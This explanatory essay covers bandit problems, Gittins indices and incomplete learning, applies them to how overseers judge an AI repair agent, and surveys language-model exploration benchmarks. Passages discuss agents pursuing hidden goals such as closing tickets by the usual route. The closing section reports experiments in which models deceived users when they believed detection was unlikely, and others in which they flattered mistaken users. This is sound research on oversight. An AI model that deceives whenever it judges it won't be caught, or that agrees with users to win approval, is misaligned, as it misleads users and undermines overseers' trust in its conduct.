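As with the diagnostic checks, looking only one step ahead can mislead. In an example from Scully and Terenin, an agent pays 1 to open a box and may keep the contents of only one box. It already has an open box worth 10. One closed box holds 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing; another holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose the first, which improves its expected result by 1, compared with 0.6 for the second. But if it may open both, it should start with the second, which has an index of 13, compared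 with 12 for the first. Starting with the second box yields 11.4 on average, while starting with the first yields 11.3. An evaluator who compared only the immediate improvements would mark the optimal choice as an error.

### Why the highest index wins, and when it doesn't

One proof that the agent should always choose the option with the highest Gittins index uses an imaginary casino that charges for each use of an option. The index is the option's fair charge, which *Algorithms and Uncertainty*, a set of lecture notes from 2018–19, defines as the fee at which a player is indifferent between playing and leaving.

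The casino starts each option at its fair charge. Whenever bad results make a player unwilling to continue at the current fee, the casino lowers the fee just enough to keep the player in, and never raises it afterward. Under these rules, no player can expect a profit from any option, or from any way of switching between options, so the expected discounted rewards can't exceed the expected discounted fees.

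A player who always uses the option with the highest fee breaks even, because this player never leaves an option while it is worth more than its fee. This player also pays the largest possible discounted total in fees, because each option's fee can only fall, and taking the highest first puts the largest fees in the earliest rounds, when they are discounted least. The player's rewards equal this total, so nobody can earn more.

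The argument holds only if each option stays unchanged while the agent uses another, and results from one option carry no information about the rest. It also requires geometric discounting, so that delaying an option by one round shrinks all its future gains and losses by the same factor. Lattimore's *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives an example in which the rule fails with only two rounds left. One option has an estimated payoff of 0 and a variance of 1, and the agent is surer about the other, which has a variance of 1/2. An index rule adapted to the two rounds chooses the second option once its estimated payoff exceeds 0.082, but the optimal plan chooses it only above 0.116. Between those values, the rule chooses the better-known option when it should still try the other.

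If the agent already knows the payoff of one of two options exactly, an index adjusted for the rounds remaining does give the optimal plan over a fixed number of rounds. Lattimore credits this to Bradt, Johnson and Karlin, who proved in 1956 that the agent should use the unknown option while its index exceeds the known payoff, then switch permanently to the known option. The agent has no reason to switch back because it learns nothing new from the known option.

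The rule also breaks, in a different way, when options are linked. If the new script shares code with the familiar repair, the failure of one lowers the agent's estimate of the other, and scoring each option separately can't capture that. Scully and Terenin stress that the index often still performs very well in such problems. An evaluator can use it as a rough guide, but a small departure from it doesn't show that the agent chose badly.

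### Optimal agents that never find the best option

In the earlier example with two incidents and a flat prior, suppose the new repair actually works 70% of the time. The agent is right to try it first. In 30% of runs, that attempt fails, the agent lowers its estimate of the new repair's success rate from 50% to 33%, and it uses the familiar repair for the second incident. Given what the agent knows, it is right to switch after one failure, even though the new repair is better.

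More incidents don't necessarily correct the mistake. With γ = 0.9 and an unlimited number of incidents, a first failure still lowers the index to about 0.50, below the familiar repair's 0.55, so the agent never tries the 70% repair again. It may also abandon that repair later, if failures overtake successes after a good start. It does one or the other in more than 40% of runs, and its chance of success is then 15 percentage points lower in every later incident.

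After one failure, this agent still assigns a probability of about 20% to the new repair being better than the familiar one, so it can truthfully report that it may be making a permanent mistake. It stops because it values avoiding more failed repairs above finding out which repair is better.

Economists call this outcome incomplete learning, and they first studied it in sellers' pricing decisions. In 1974 Michael Rothschild considered a seller that doesn't know how demand depends on price. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* recounts his finding that such a seller often faces the equivalent of a two-armed bandit. Each price is an option, and customers' responses reveal demand at that price. A seller that follows the optimal policy with a limited set of prices may never learn the true demand.

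*Denumerable-Armed Bandits* (Banks and Sundaram, 1992) proves a more general result. It assumes independent options, each with a finite number of possible types, and geometric discounting over an endless future. Under these assumptions, the option an optimal agent selects at any point has a positive probability of remaining an optimal choice forever, so the agent may never try the others again, even if one is better. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) links this effect to the discounting of future rewards. *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* (Francetich and Kreps, 2023) states the strongest version, that with independent options, any discounting leaves some chance that the decision-maker optimally settles for an inferior one.

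Banks and Sundaram also looked at whether long survival is a sign of quality. If higher rewards are always stronger evidence of a better type, then better types are more likely to survive. Without that condition, a worse type can be more likely to last. So when an optimal agent has stayed with an option for years, that doesn't always mean the option is a good one.

### Why patience helps

A more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, expects about a hundred incidents instead of ten, so it would try the new repair again after a first failure. In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One*, Kelly (1981) considered options that are all unknown, independent and initially alike. He showed that as γ approaches 1, the optimal policy approaches using the option that has failed least often so far, with ties going to the one with the most successes.

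Under that rule, the agent ends up learning the success rate of every option. An option that sometimes fails will eventually have more failures than the others, and the agent must then go back to them. It therefore keeps gathering results from every option.

The agent doesn't necessarily end up using only the best repair. Suppose two repairs work 70% and 55% of the time, so the first averages 3.3 uses per failure and the second 2.2. Kelly's rule keeps their failure counts level, so the better repair gets only about 60% of the incidents, however long the series runs. An agent with γ slightly below 1 would follow this rule for a long time and then settle on one repair, with a small chance of settling on the worse one. Kelly's rule is the limit of such plans as γ approaches 1, and it isn't a good way to run a service indefinitely.

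Researchers also differ on how much complete learning matters. Jacko describes one school, following Herbert Robbins, that puts finding the better option first and limiting the reward lost during the search second. The schools that follow Gittins and Donald Berry weigh learning against immediate reward, so they accept a permanent mistake if avoiding it would sacrifice too much reward. An overseer who thinks the agent should have found the best repair by now may be applying the first standard to an agent built on the second.

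### What the agent's usual choice can teach it

A short-sighted agent can get stuck even when it is considering only two hypotheses. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller that always charges the price it expects will earn the most from the next customer. Firms that set prices by statistical methods commonly do this. The seller updates its belief correctly after each sale or refusal but never chooses a price in order to learn.

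In one of their examples, the probability that a customer buys at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. At a price of 1, customers buy half the time in both cases, so the seller learns nothing from whether a customer buys. The seller charges exactly 1 when it gives the second case a probability of two-thirds. As its belief nears two-thirds, its price nears 1, and it learns less from each customer. Harrison and colleagues prove that the belief can approach this point but can't cross it.

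Their formula gives a seller that starts at 50:50 a 100% chance of getting stuck there if the second case is true and a 50% chance if the first is, or 75% overall. Once the seller is stuck, its loss grows with every customer. In their simulations, the average loss after 500 customers equaled the profit from about 27 ideal sales. A small change kept the seller from getting stuck. If it tried a deliberately different price whenever its belief came close to two-thirds, its total loss after 2,000 customers was only about four sales' worth.

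That seller fails partly because it is short-sighted. But Harrison and colleagues cite Andrew McLennan (1984), who found that for some demand curves, a seller following the optimal discounted policy can also end up at the uninformative price. Planning ahead makes this less likely but doesn't always prevent it. A short-sighted seller doesn't always get stuck, either. In another of Harrison and colleagues' examples, its best price skips past the uninformative one, and it learns the truth quickly.

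Links between options can also have the opposite effect, helping an agent find the best option even if it never deliberately explores. *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy* (Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, 2008) analyses options whose payoffs all depend on one unknown quantity, each to a different degree. Every choice teaches the agent about that quantity, and so about every option. As a result, a greedy agent, which always takes the option with the highest estimated payoff, settles on the best one with probability 1, as does an optimal agent.

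They also showed that both greedy and optimal agents may wrongly settle on an option for good if its payoff doesn't depend on the unknown quantity and it is the best choice for some values of that quantity. This can happen because choosing the option teaches the agent nothing. The familiar repair is an option of this kind. In the original incident, however, the cause was either A or B, so if the repair for A had failed, the agent would have known at once that the cause was B. It couldn't have kept making the mistake, though making it once might have done serious damage.

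To judge an agent that has settled on one repair, it helps to ask whether using that repair would reveal a mistake. If each use also gives evidence about the alternatives, the agent should correct a wrong choice, so persisting with one is suspicious. Without such evidence, the agent could persist with a wrong choice indefinitely even if its reasoning were sound.

A bad prior is also harder to correct when an agent learns by acting. Someone who only predicts the weather sees the weather whatever they predicted, so the data soon correct a poor starting belief. A bandit agent collects its own data, so a prior that underrates one option can keep it from gathering the results that would correct the prior. Lattimore proves that index rules eventually recover from any reasonable normal (bell-shaped) prior if there are enough rounds and no discounting, but warns that the agent can lose a lot of reward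 along the way. With discounting, the agent may never recover, and some priors are so lopsided that no evidence it collects will change its choice.

### What an overseer can infer from a lasting mistake

Suppose an overseer learns from another team that the new repair works 70% of the time, and sees that the agent has used the familiar one for months. The overseer might suspect that the agent cares about something other than fixing the service, such as closing tickets by the usual route. An agent with that goal would use the familiar repair in every run, but a sound agent with a flat prior and γ = 0.9 would end up doing the same in more than 40% of runs. The observed behavior is therefore at most about 2.3 times as probable if the agent has the wrong goal as if it is sound. An overseer who had given the wrong goal a 10% chance should raise that to about 20%, which is enough to justify investigating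 further but hardly enough to conclude that the agent has the wrong goal.

The agent's history is much more informative than its present habit. An agent with a flat prior will have tried the new repair at least once and abandoned it after a failure. An agent that never tried it would need a firmer prior, and should be able to point to the experience behind that prior. If there is no record of either a trial or earlier experience, incomplete learning doesn't explain the choice.

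Several independent histories are better still, because bad luck in early trials affects only some agents. If twenty copies of the agent learned separately on twenty services, each starting with a flat prior, we would expect roughly eight or nine to abandon the 70% repair. If all twenty abandoned it, luck would be a very poor explanation. The copies might share an unfavourable prior, a habit of giving up on anything new, or a goal that the new repair doesn't serve. Their uniform behaviour wouldn't show which of these was the cause.

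The overseer should also ask how far ahead the agent was planning. If the developers set γ at 0.9 but the service will fail thousands of times, the agent has settled on a repair far too soon for the people who depend on the service, although it solved the problem it was given. An agent that counts only its own incidents will also try new repairs too rarely when other teams could use its results, because most of the benefit goes to those teams. In both cases the overseer can correct the horizon, or require an occasional trial of the neglected repair, without concluding that the agent reasons badly.

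Outside evidence can also give an agent that has stopped experimenting a reason to try again. Suppose the agent tried the new repair once, saw it fail, and now has a belief of Beta(1, 2) about its success rate. If the overseer supplies two successful uses from a comparable service, the belief becomes Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 60%, and the agent should switch even if only one incident remains. If it accepts the two results as relevant but keeps using the familiar repair, it can no longer justify that choice by the risk of failures while it learns.

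## How close trained models come to optimal learning

An agent that commits early deserves the benefit of the doubt only if it is good at deciding when to stop. If the overseer knows that the repair agent plans well, the agent's decision to stop after one check suggests that it had a strong prior. The overseer can't infer this if the agent simply tends to stop after one check. When researchers have measured how close trained systems come to optimal learning, the results have ranged from almost exact agreement in small networks to large, systematic errors in language models.

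### Why training on many tasks rewards optimal learning

Suppose developers train a small neural network on simulated services. For each service, the simulator draws the success rate of a new repair at random between 0 and 100%. The network handles twenty incidents per service, choosing each time between the new repair and a familiar one and storing the results in memory. Its memory is wiped before the next service. Training adjusts the network to increase its average number of successes across services.

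With enough services, that average approaches the expected return under the simulator's distribution of success rates, so the Bayes-optimal policy for a flat prior gets the best possible training score. A network that stops trying new repairs too early or too late scores lower, and training moves it away from that behavior without anyone having to program Bayes' rule or give it the prior.

This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes it as learning on two levels. Slow training across many tasks extracts what the tasks have in common, which then serves as the prior for fast learning within each new task.

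In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether real networks reach the optimum on fourteen small problems with known exact solutions. In ten of them, the network predicted the next observation, such as the next toss of a biased coin. The other four were two-armed bandit problems, for which the optimal player used Gittins indices. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

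On the prediction tasks, the evaluation compared the network's probabilities with those of an exact Bayesian predictor. On the bandit tasks it compared rewards, because several policies can be equally good. Across 500 episodes and ten separately trained networks per task, the networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. Networks with different random starting weights behaved differently early in training, then converged on the same behaviour.

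Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether the networks worked like Bayesian agents internally. In a success-or-failure bandit, an optimal player needs to remember only the number of successes and failures for each option. The researchers trained one translator from the network's memory states to the optimal agent's and another in the opposite direction, then checked whether the translated states produced the same outputs. Translating the network's states into the optimal agent's worked well. The reverse sometimes failed, probably because the networks remembered more than they needed, such as the order of heads and tails. Matching states alone would have been weak evidence, because on the bandits even untrained networks' states matched fairly well.

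These results apply when the network can represent the optimal policy and training reaches it. Mikulik and colleagues warn that either condition may not hold in more complex tasks. The network is also optimal only for the tasks it trained on. If A caused nine in ten of the simulated failures, the network will act on a 9:1 prior in favor of A wherever someone installs it.

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) had already applied the idea to problems where exact Bayesian planning is infeasible. One part of the system turns experience into an approximate belief about the current task, and another chooses actions based on that belief. In the paper's example, an agent searches a grid for a goal in an unknown cell and returns to its starting point every 15 steps. The paper compares variBAD with posterior sampling, a common shortcut in which the agent picks one possible goal at random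 according to its belief, walks straight there, and picks another if the goal isn't there.

From the second episode on, the Bayes-optimal agent did as well as an agent that knew the goal, and variBAD did so from the third. Posterior sampling needed six episodes because the agent kept crossing cells it had already searched. Its beliefs were correct throughout, so the delay came entirely from poor choices about where to look.

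### Language models choosing between two options

These older experiments tested small networks on the kind of problem they had trained on. Language models learn mainly from predicting text and then from rewards on a wide range of tasks, many of which require little exploration. Hoppmann and Scholz note that large models increasingly show abilities that once required purpose-built meta-training, but that it's hard to tell how much of this is genuine meta-learning.

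Studies from 2024 and 2025 mostly found that language models explored poorly. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) reports that models often struggled to explore, though those with better reasoning and language ability did better. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately. Every model tested was worse than a simple linear regression at using past results to choose the best option. The models were more useful when there were many options with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest sensible ones to try. In *EconEvals* (2025), neither of two prompts consistently made Gemini 1.5 Pro explore more, and models that explored more did not reliably score higher.

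Training for task success can also reduce exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents roam an environment without a task and measured the share of important places, objects and states they discovered. Reinforcement learning on tasks lowered this share from 28.5% to 18.8% for a small model, Qwen3-4B.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) gives the clearest example of models committing early. In the study, a model delegated 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to one of two peers. Peer A was right 60% of the time and peer B 50%, but the model wasn't given these rates. The prompt for each choice listed how often the model had asked each peer and how often each had been right. It also included a warning that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

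Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 times. They tended to lock on to one peer within a few rounds and keep it for nearly all 50, and often it was the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others. Choi and colleagues compared them with a standard exploration rule, the upper confidence bound (UCB), which chooses the peer with the highest value of:

observed success rate + √(log t / n)

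Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has asked that peer. Suppose A has answered six of ten questions correctly and B has answered its only question incorrectly. A scores 0.6 + 0.49 = 1.09 and B scores 0 + 1.55 = 1.55, so the rule selects B next. In the experiment, the rule usually ended up favouring the better peer while still trying the other.

An agent that reasons well can still choose the worse peer, B, because the two are hard to tell apart. If an agent asked each peer 25 questions, B would have more correct answers about 20% of the time. UCB is also suboptimal, since it still rewards exploration in the final round, when no later choice can benefit. But Choi and colleagues also ran the game with A right only 10% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B still frequently gave A almost every question. An agent with a flat prior would have turned to B after a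 few failures.

A further experiment investigated the source of the problem by giving Qwen more help choosing between peers that were right 60% and 40% of the time. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen mostly used the worse peer during the last ten rounds in 50% of runs. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt reduced this to 23.3%, and having a calculator work out the scores reduced it to zero. Qwen could act on exploration scores when it was given them, but didn't reliably produce them itself.

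Some benchmarks count as a failure any run in which a model abandons the best option. *DORA Explorer* (2026), for example, reports how often a model never chooses the best option in the second half of a run. An evaluator should compare that figure with an optimal agent's, because an optimal agent can also abandon the best option. In the earlier repair example, an optimal agent with γ = 0.9 abandoned the better repair in more than 40% of runs.

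*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that doesn't require knowing the optimal policy. Its puzzles have tempting but mediocre solutions that are easy to find early. In one, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with many low hills and one tall, narrow peak. GPT-5 reached 85% of the maximum height with 36 queries and 72% with 48, while a simple program that spread out most of its queries before refining its best result reached 94% and 97%.

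They then split a model's budget among several independent attempts and kept the best result. They proved that this can't improve on an optimal strategy that uses the whole budget in one attempt, yet it consistently helped the models. An evaluator can use the same method, because an agent that gains from splitting its budget on these puzzles must have been exploring badly.

### Agents that receive the probabilities

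To decide when to stop, a language model usually has to estimate its prior or some of the costs, and its mistakes may come from that estimate. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, February 2026) tested this by giving a small model, Qwen3-8B, explicit probabilities.

The simplest task is a game with three boxes, one of which holds a prize worth 1. The agent can guess, or first check a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by γ. The reference policy guesses once a box's probability of holding the prize exceeds γ, and otherwise checks the most probable box. If that box's probability is 0.7, the policy guesses immediately when γ is 0.6 but checks first when γ is 0.8.

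| Agent | Followed the reference policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 100% | 0.649 |
| Model with probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Model with reasoning only | 23% | 0.476 |
| Model with probabilities only | 20% | 0.436 |

The model needed both the probabilities and the chance to reason before acting. No agent can apply the policy without the probabilities, so the 23% isn't evidence of bad reasoning. The reference policy is slightly too cautious in some cases. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a γ of 0.75, it checks first and earns 0.694 on average, whereas guessing immediately earns 0.7. Such differences are too small to affect the main comparison.

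The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. In one, the model could answer a factual question from memory or accept a penalty to retrieve a document first. With reasoning switched off, it retrieved a document for 97.7% of questions, almost regardless of the penalty. With reasoning, it retrieved for 61.4% but adapted only weakly to the size of the penalty. When Ding and colleagues gave the model an estimate of its chance of answering correctly from memory, it retrieved more often when the penalty was small and less often when it was large, but its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. The estimate was the model's own stated confidence after a statistical correction that cut its average error from 0.618 to 0.029.

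In the other task, the model wrote code to read a data file whose format it had to guess from the filename. It could test one feature of the format at a time or just run the code. Without explicit format probabilities, it always tested first, even when the penalty for running the code was relatively low. Reinforcement learning raised its reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but it still always tested first. When the model was given the probabilities, it sometimes ran the code first, depending on the penalties, and with training its reward reached 0.268.

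A fixed habit of checking first can look like prudence, and the repair agent could have a similar habit of running exactly one check. This habit would be hard to detect from a single incident, because a sound agent also stops after one check in about 74% of incidents. But a sound agent would stop after one check in ten incidents in a row only about 5% of the time, so such a run is about 20 times as likely if the agent has the habit.

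Agents that search for information can have the opposite problem. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents rarely used their own judgments of search results to decide when to stop. When the experimenters told Qwen3-8B that it could answer without evidence, it stopped earlier but made no more use of what it had found. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) describes agents that had enough evidence to answer but kept looking for confirmation until they ran out of turns.

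### Newer models with noisy measurements

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026) tested more recent models in a simulated laboratory. An agent had 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, most of which didn't work at all. Each reading was noisy, so a high one could come from a good candidate or from luck. The agent could use each measurement to test a new candidate or retest an old one, and at the end it nominated one candidate. The table gives results for an artificial set of candidates and for real data on a protein called GB1. The best candidate scores 8.76 in both.

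| | Repeats, artificial | Final pick, artificial | Repeats, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the artificial set, every model did worse than a simple rule that tries small changes to its best candidate so far. The comparison favours the rule somewhat, because Karim and Keon chose the rule's number of repeats after seeing which number worked best, and the models had no tools. GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the rule on GB1, though the difference is uncertain.

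Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 mostly repeated measurements they had already made. Giving them a summary of their readings hardly changed this, but giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats, and two of the three then chose much better on GB1. They had apparently been repeating measurements because they had run out of new candidates to try, rather than because they cared too much about certainty.

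Gemini 3.1 Pro had a different problem on the artificial set. It explored about as well as the scripted rule but often chose its winner because of one lucky reading. When Karim and Keon replaced its last round with repeats of its leading candidates, it recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by picking the wrong one. It would probably have needed to repeat promising measurements throughout.

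### Better than experts at machine-learning experiments

The best models do much better on *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), a benchmark of eight machine-learning research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries out the experiments. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, with at least two on each problem. The best human attempt on each problem is the baseline.

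They measured how much computing the model and the expert each needed to reach the same score. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.84 for Opus 4.8 and 0.03 for GPT-4, from 2023. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the results for GPT-4, GPT-5 and small Qwen models may be weak evidence about the best current ones.

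Newer models are also less likely to settle for their first solution. Older ones such as o1 often found a working solution and then only adjusted its settings. After the first 30 hours of computing, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs improved their result, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

An efficient experimenter can skip an experiment if it already knows roughly what the result will be. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier results in the same run. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from assuming that the last score will repeat and the lowest error that random variation allows. These models can predict results to a meaningful extent, but they are still wrong enough that they could skip experiments they should have run.

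Fable 5.1 still handles noise poorly. It rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could easily mistake luck for progress, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the simulated laboratory. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

Clear feedback probably helps too. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. The human experts could see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model compares with experts under the same conditions.

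Choosing a research question is a different skill, which TasteVal doesn't measure. TASTE, an August 2026 benchmark from Anthropic, comes closer to measuring it. It contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers have compared. Human researchers agree with its labels only an estimated 77% of the time, so a model that disagrees with a label isn't necessarily showing poor judgment.

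### How much to presume in a given case

An overseer has the most reason to presume that an agent's early commitment is justified when the agent trained on many simulated failures and matched the exact solution in simple cases. If such an agent stops after one check, it probably stopped at about the right time for the failures it trained on. The overseer would then do better to check whether the real failures resemble the simulated ones.

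The presumption should be weaker for a general-purpose language model, and how much weaker depends on the version. We shouldn't assume that Opus 5.5 locks on to options because Qwen2.5-7B does. But Opus 5.5's success in TasteVal doesn't establish that it stops at the right time when repairing services. Even beating the best human attempt doesn't show that a model is optimal, because nobody knows the optimal policy for those research problems.

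The presumption depends at least as much on the task as on the model. It is strongest when feedback is quick and clear and the agent knows the costs. It should be weaker when a single reading may be misleading, since even recent models often fail to repeat such readings. The repair agent's check is wrong 20% of the time, so the model's general ability is not enough to justify stopping after one result.

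In the repair example, that support is the agent's familiarity with similar failures, which it wouldn't have on a new system. Familiarity seems to matter in the experiments too. Karim and Keon scrambled the names of the protein variants so that models couldn't draw on what they knew, and most of the models chose poorly. In TasteVal, where the models did well, they could use many published methods. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The two tests differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

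If, before acting, the agent states its prior and its estimates of the losses from further checking and from error, the overseer can rely less on presumption. Anyone can then use those numbers to solve the stopping problem and see whether the agent should have run another check.

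## Checking where the model's prior comes from

Suppose the repair agent has stated its numbers, and an engineer has confirmed that one check was enough given its prior of 0.9 for cause A. If A causes only half of these failures, the agent's plan is bad even though it is Bayes-optimal for that prior. Almost any behaviour is optimal under some prior, so showing that an agent reasons perfectly doesn't excuse its conduct until someone has also checked the prior.

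### A prior that makes almost any habit optimal

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action by taking the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. It is a useful test case because it gives some probability to every computable environment, meaning roughly any world that a program could simulate.

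The proof can start from any policy that a program can carry out, even a foolish one such as "always start repair A without checking". In this example, each incident gives a reward of 1 if the service recovers and 0 if it doesn't.

1. Start with an ordinary prior, ξ, which gives every computable environment some probability.
2. Define an extra environment, ν, that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, every later reward is 0.
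3. Choose a small number ε, such as 0.01, and mix the two into a new prior, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

When we rescale the weights to sum to 1, ν gets 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%, and ξ gets the remaining 1%. The new prior includes ξ, so the agent still gives every computable environment some probability.

While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ predict the same observations. The likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so the 99% never changes. If the agent departs from the policy, it gets nothing under ν and an average of at most 1 per incident under ξ:

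value of departing ≤ [1/(1 + ε)] × 0 + [ε/(1 + ε)] × 1 < ε

Following the policy is therefore the only optimal choice whenever the agent expects it to yield a reward above ε. With ε at 0.01, an agent that expects repair A to work in 2% of incidents will keep using it and never try B. Leike and Hutter call a prior that causes this behavior a dogmatic prior.

The agent's initial odds of 100:1 on ν are not that extreme, since four agreeing diagnostic checks would shift them by a factor of 256. The agent keeps this belief because its own behaviour never produces evidence against it. An agent with a sound prior may try a good repair and abandon it after an unlucky result, whereas a dogmatic agent never tries it.

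A dogmatic agent can do worse than chance. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted binary digit, a policy that is right a third of the time still earns some reward, so the agent can get stuck with it even though tossing a coin would be right half the time. Looking further ahead doesn't help, and an agent that cares only about its next reward predicts well because a threat to later rewards can't deter it.

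Leike and Hutter note an exception in which the Bayes-optimal policy does approach the best possible one. This happens when the agent considers only environments where it can always get from any situation to any other, and its planning horizon keeps growing. No mistake is permanent in such environments, so the prior can't make the agent expect permanent loss. When an agent refuses even to try an alternative, the overseer should therefore ask whether the agent expects irreversible harm and what evidence it has for that.

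In some computable environments, AIXI never approaches the best achievable reward, even without a deliberately bad prior. Leike and Hutter credit this result to Laurent Orseau. AIXI does learn to predict the rewards of its own policy, so an overseer could find that the agent's forecasts for the repairs it makes are perfect and still not know whether a better repair exists.

Deliberate exploration helps. BayesExp, a variant of AIXI, explores in bursts, and its average shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks to zero over time. But it sometimes has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent's average shortfall can also shrink to zero if it falls into a trap where every option is poor, because no available action would do much better than the one it takes. For the repair agent, it is safer to try repair B on a copy of the service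 and show the agent the result.

### When the agent hasn't considered the truth

A dogmatic prior gives the truth too little probability, whereas a misspecified model gives it none, because the truth isn't among the agent's hypotheses. Bayes' rule can't correct a zero prior, since multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero.

Suppose the service has failed from a third cause, C, which the agent has never considered. The diagnostic check can only distinguish A from B, so assume that it points to each half the time. If the agent follows its usual stopping rule, it will repair A in 80% of such incidents and B in the rest. Each time, it will be at least 96% sure of a wrong diagnosis. The only sign of the error is that the agent runs four checks on average instead of the usual 1.9.

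A misspecified model can also lead an agent to gather evidence that seems to support the model. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, analyse this as a loop. The agent's actions determine what data it sees. From the models it can represent, it adopts the one that fits those data best. It then takes the action that this model recommends, which produces the next data. If π(a) is how often the agent takes action a, Q is the true process and Q_θ is the model with parameter θ, the best-fitting models are:

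Θ*(π) = argmin_θ Σ_a π(a) KL(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the truth and the model. An action the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so a model can be completely wrong about it without increasing the weighted divergence. An action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under the model that best fits the data produced by always taking it. Xu and colleagues adapt this concept from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo.

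The two repairs from the bandit problem illustrate this. The familiar one works 55% of the time and the new one 70%. Suppose the agent assumes that whenever one repair would work, the other would fail, so their success rates must add up to 100%. After using the familiar repair many times, it concludes that the new one works 45% of the time. It grows surer of this figure with each incident, although it has never tried the new repair. If the overseer made it alternate between the two, its best-fitting estimates would be 42.5% for the familiar repair and 57.5% for the new one. Both estimates would be wrong, but the agent would switch to the new repair, which is the better one.

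Xu and colleagues use a model of this form to explain sycophancy, where a language model agrees with a mistaken user. Their agent assumes that the more often agreement wins approval, the less often honesty does. If both actually win approval more than half the time, the agent can settle permanently on either. If both win it less than half the time, the agent infers from the failures of one that the other would do better, so it keeps switching. A broader concept, Berk–Nash rationalizability, covers such cycles. It includes every action that could be justified by a belief that fits data from other actions included in the same way.

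The paper tests these predictions on six models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the first experiment, each model answered users who had made factual errors, and the experimenters varied the chances that agreement and honesty would win approval. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the prompt included the last ten results. Models reliably settled on honesty only when it won approval more than half the time and agreement won approval less than half the time. They often stuck with agreement when both were likely to win approval, and switched frequently when both were unlikely to.

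These results match the theory, but a much simpler habit could also explain them. A model that repeats whatever was just rewarded and switches after a failure would also tend to settle on one option when both are often rewarded and alternate when both rarely are. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models held the mistaken belief that the theory attributes to them.

The second experiment tested strategic deception. Honesty always earned 10, while deception earned 100 if it succeeded and lost 100 if the model was caught, so deception was worthwhile only if the chance of being caught was below 45%. Xu and colleagues varied the real chance from 0 to 100% and gave each model one of three beliefs about it. Models with the overconfident belief, that the chance was at most 10%, deceived almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught. Models with the pessimistic belief,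 that the chance was at least 90%, almost never deceived, even when there was no risk. Models that believed the chance was between 10% and 60% deceived less as the real chance rose, but often kept deceiving after it passed 45%.

The experimenters wrote these beliefs into the models' system prompts, so the overconfident models may have been following instructions. They also learned only from results in the prompt, without further training. The experiment shows that a model may act on a stated belief despite repeated contrary results, but not that training produces such beliefs or that a prior acquired in training would be as hard to change with evidence.

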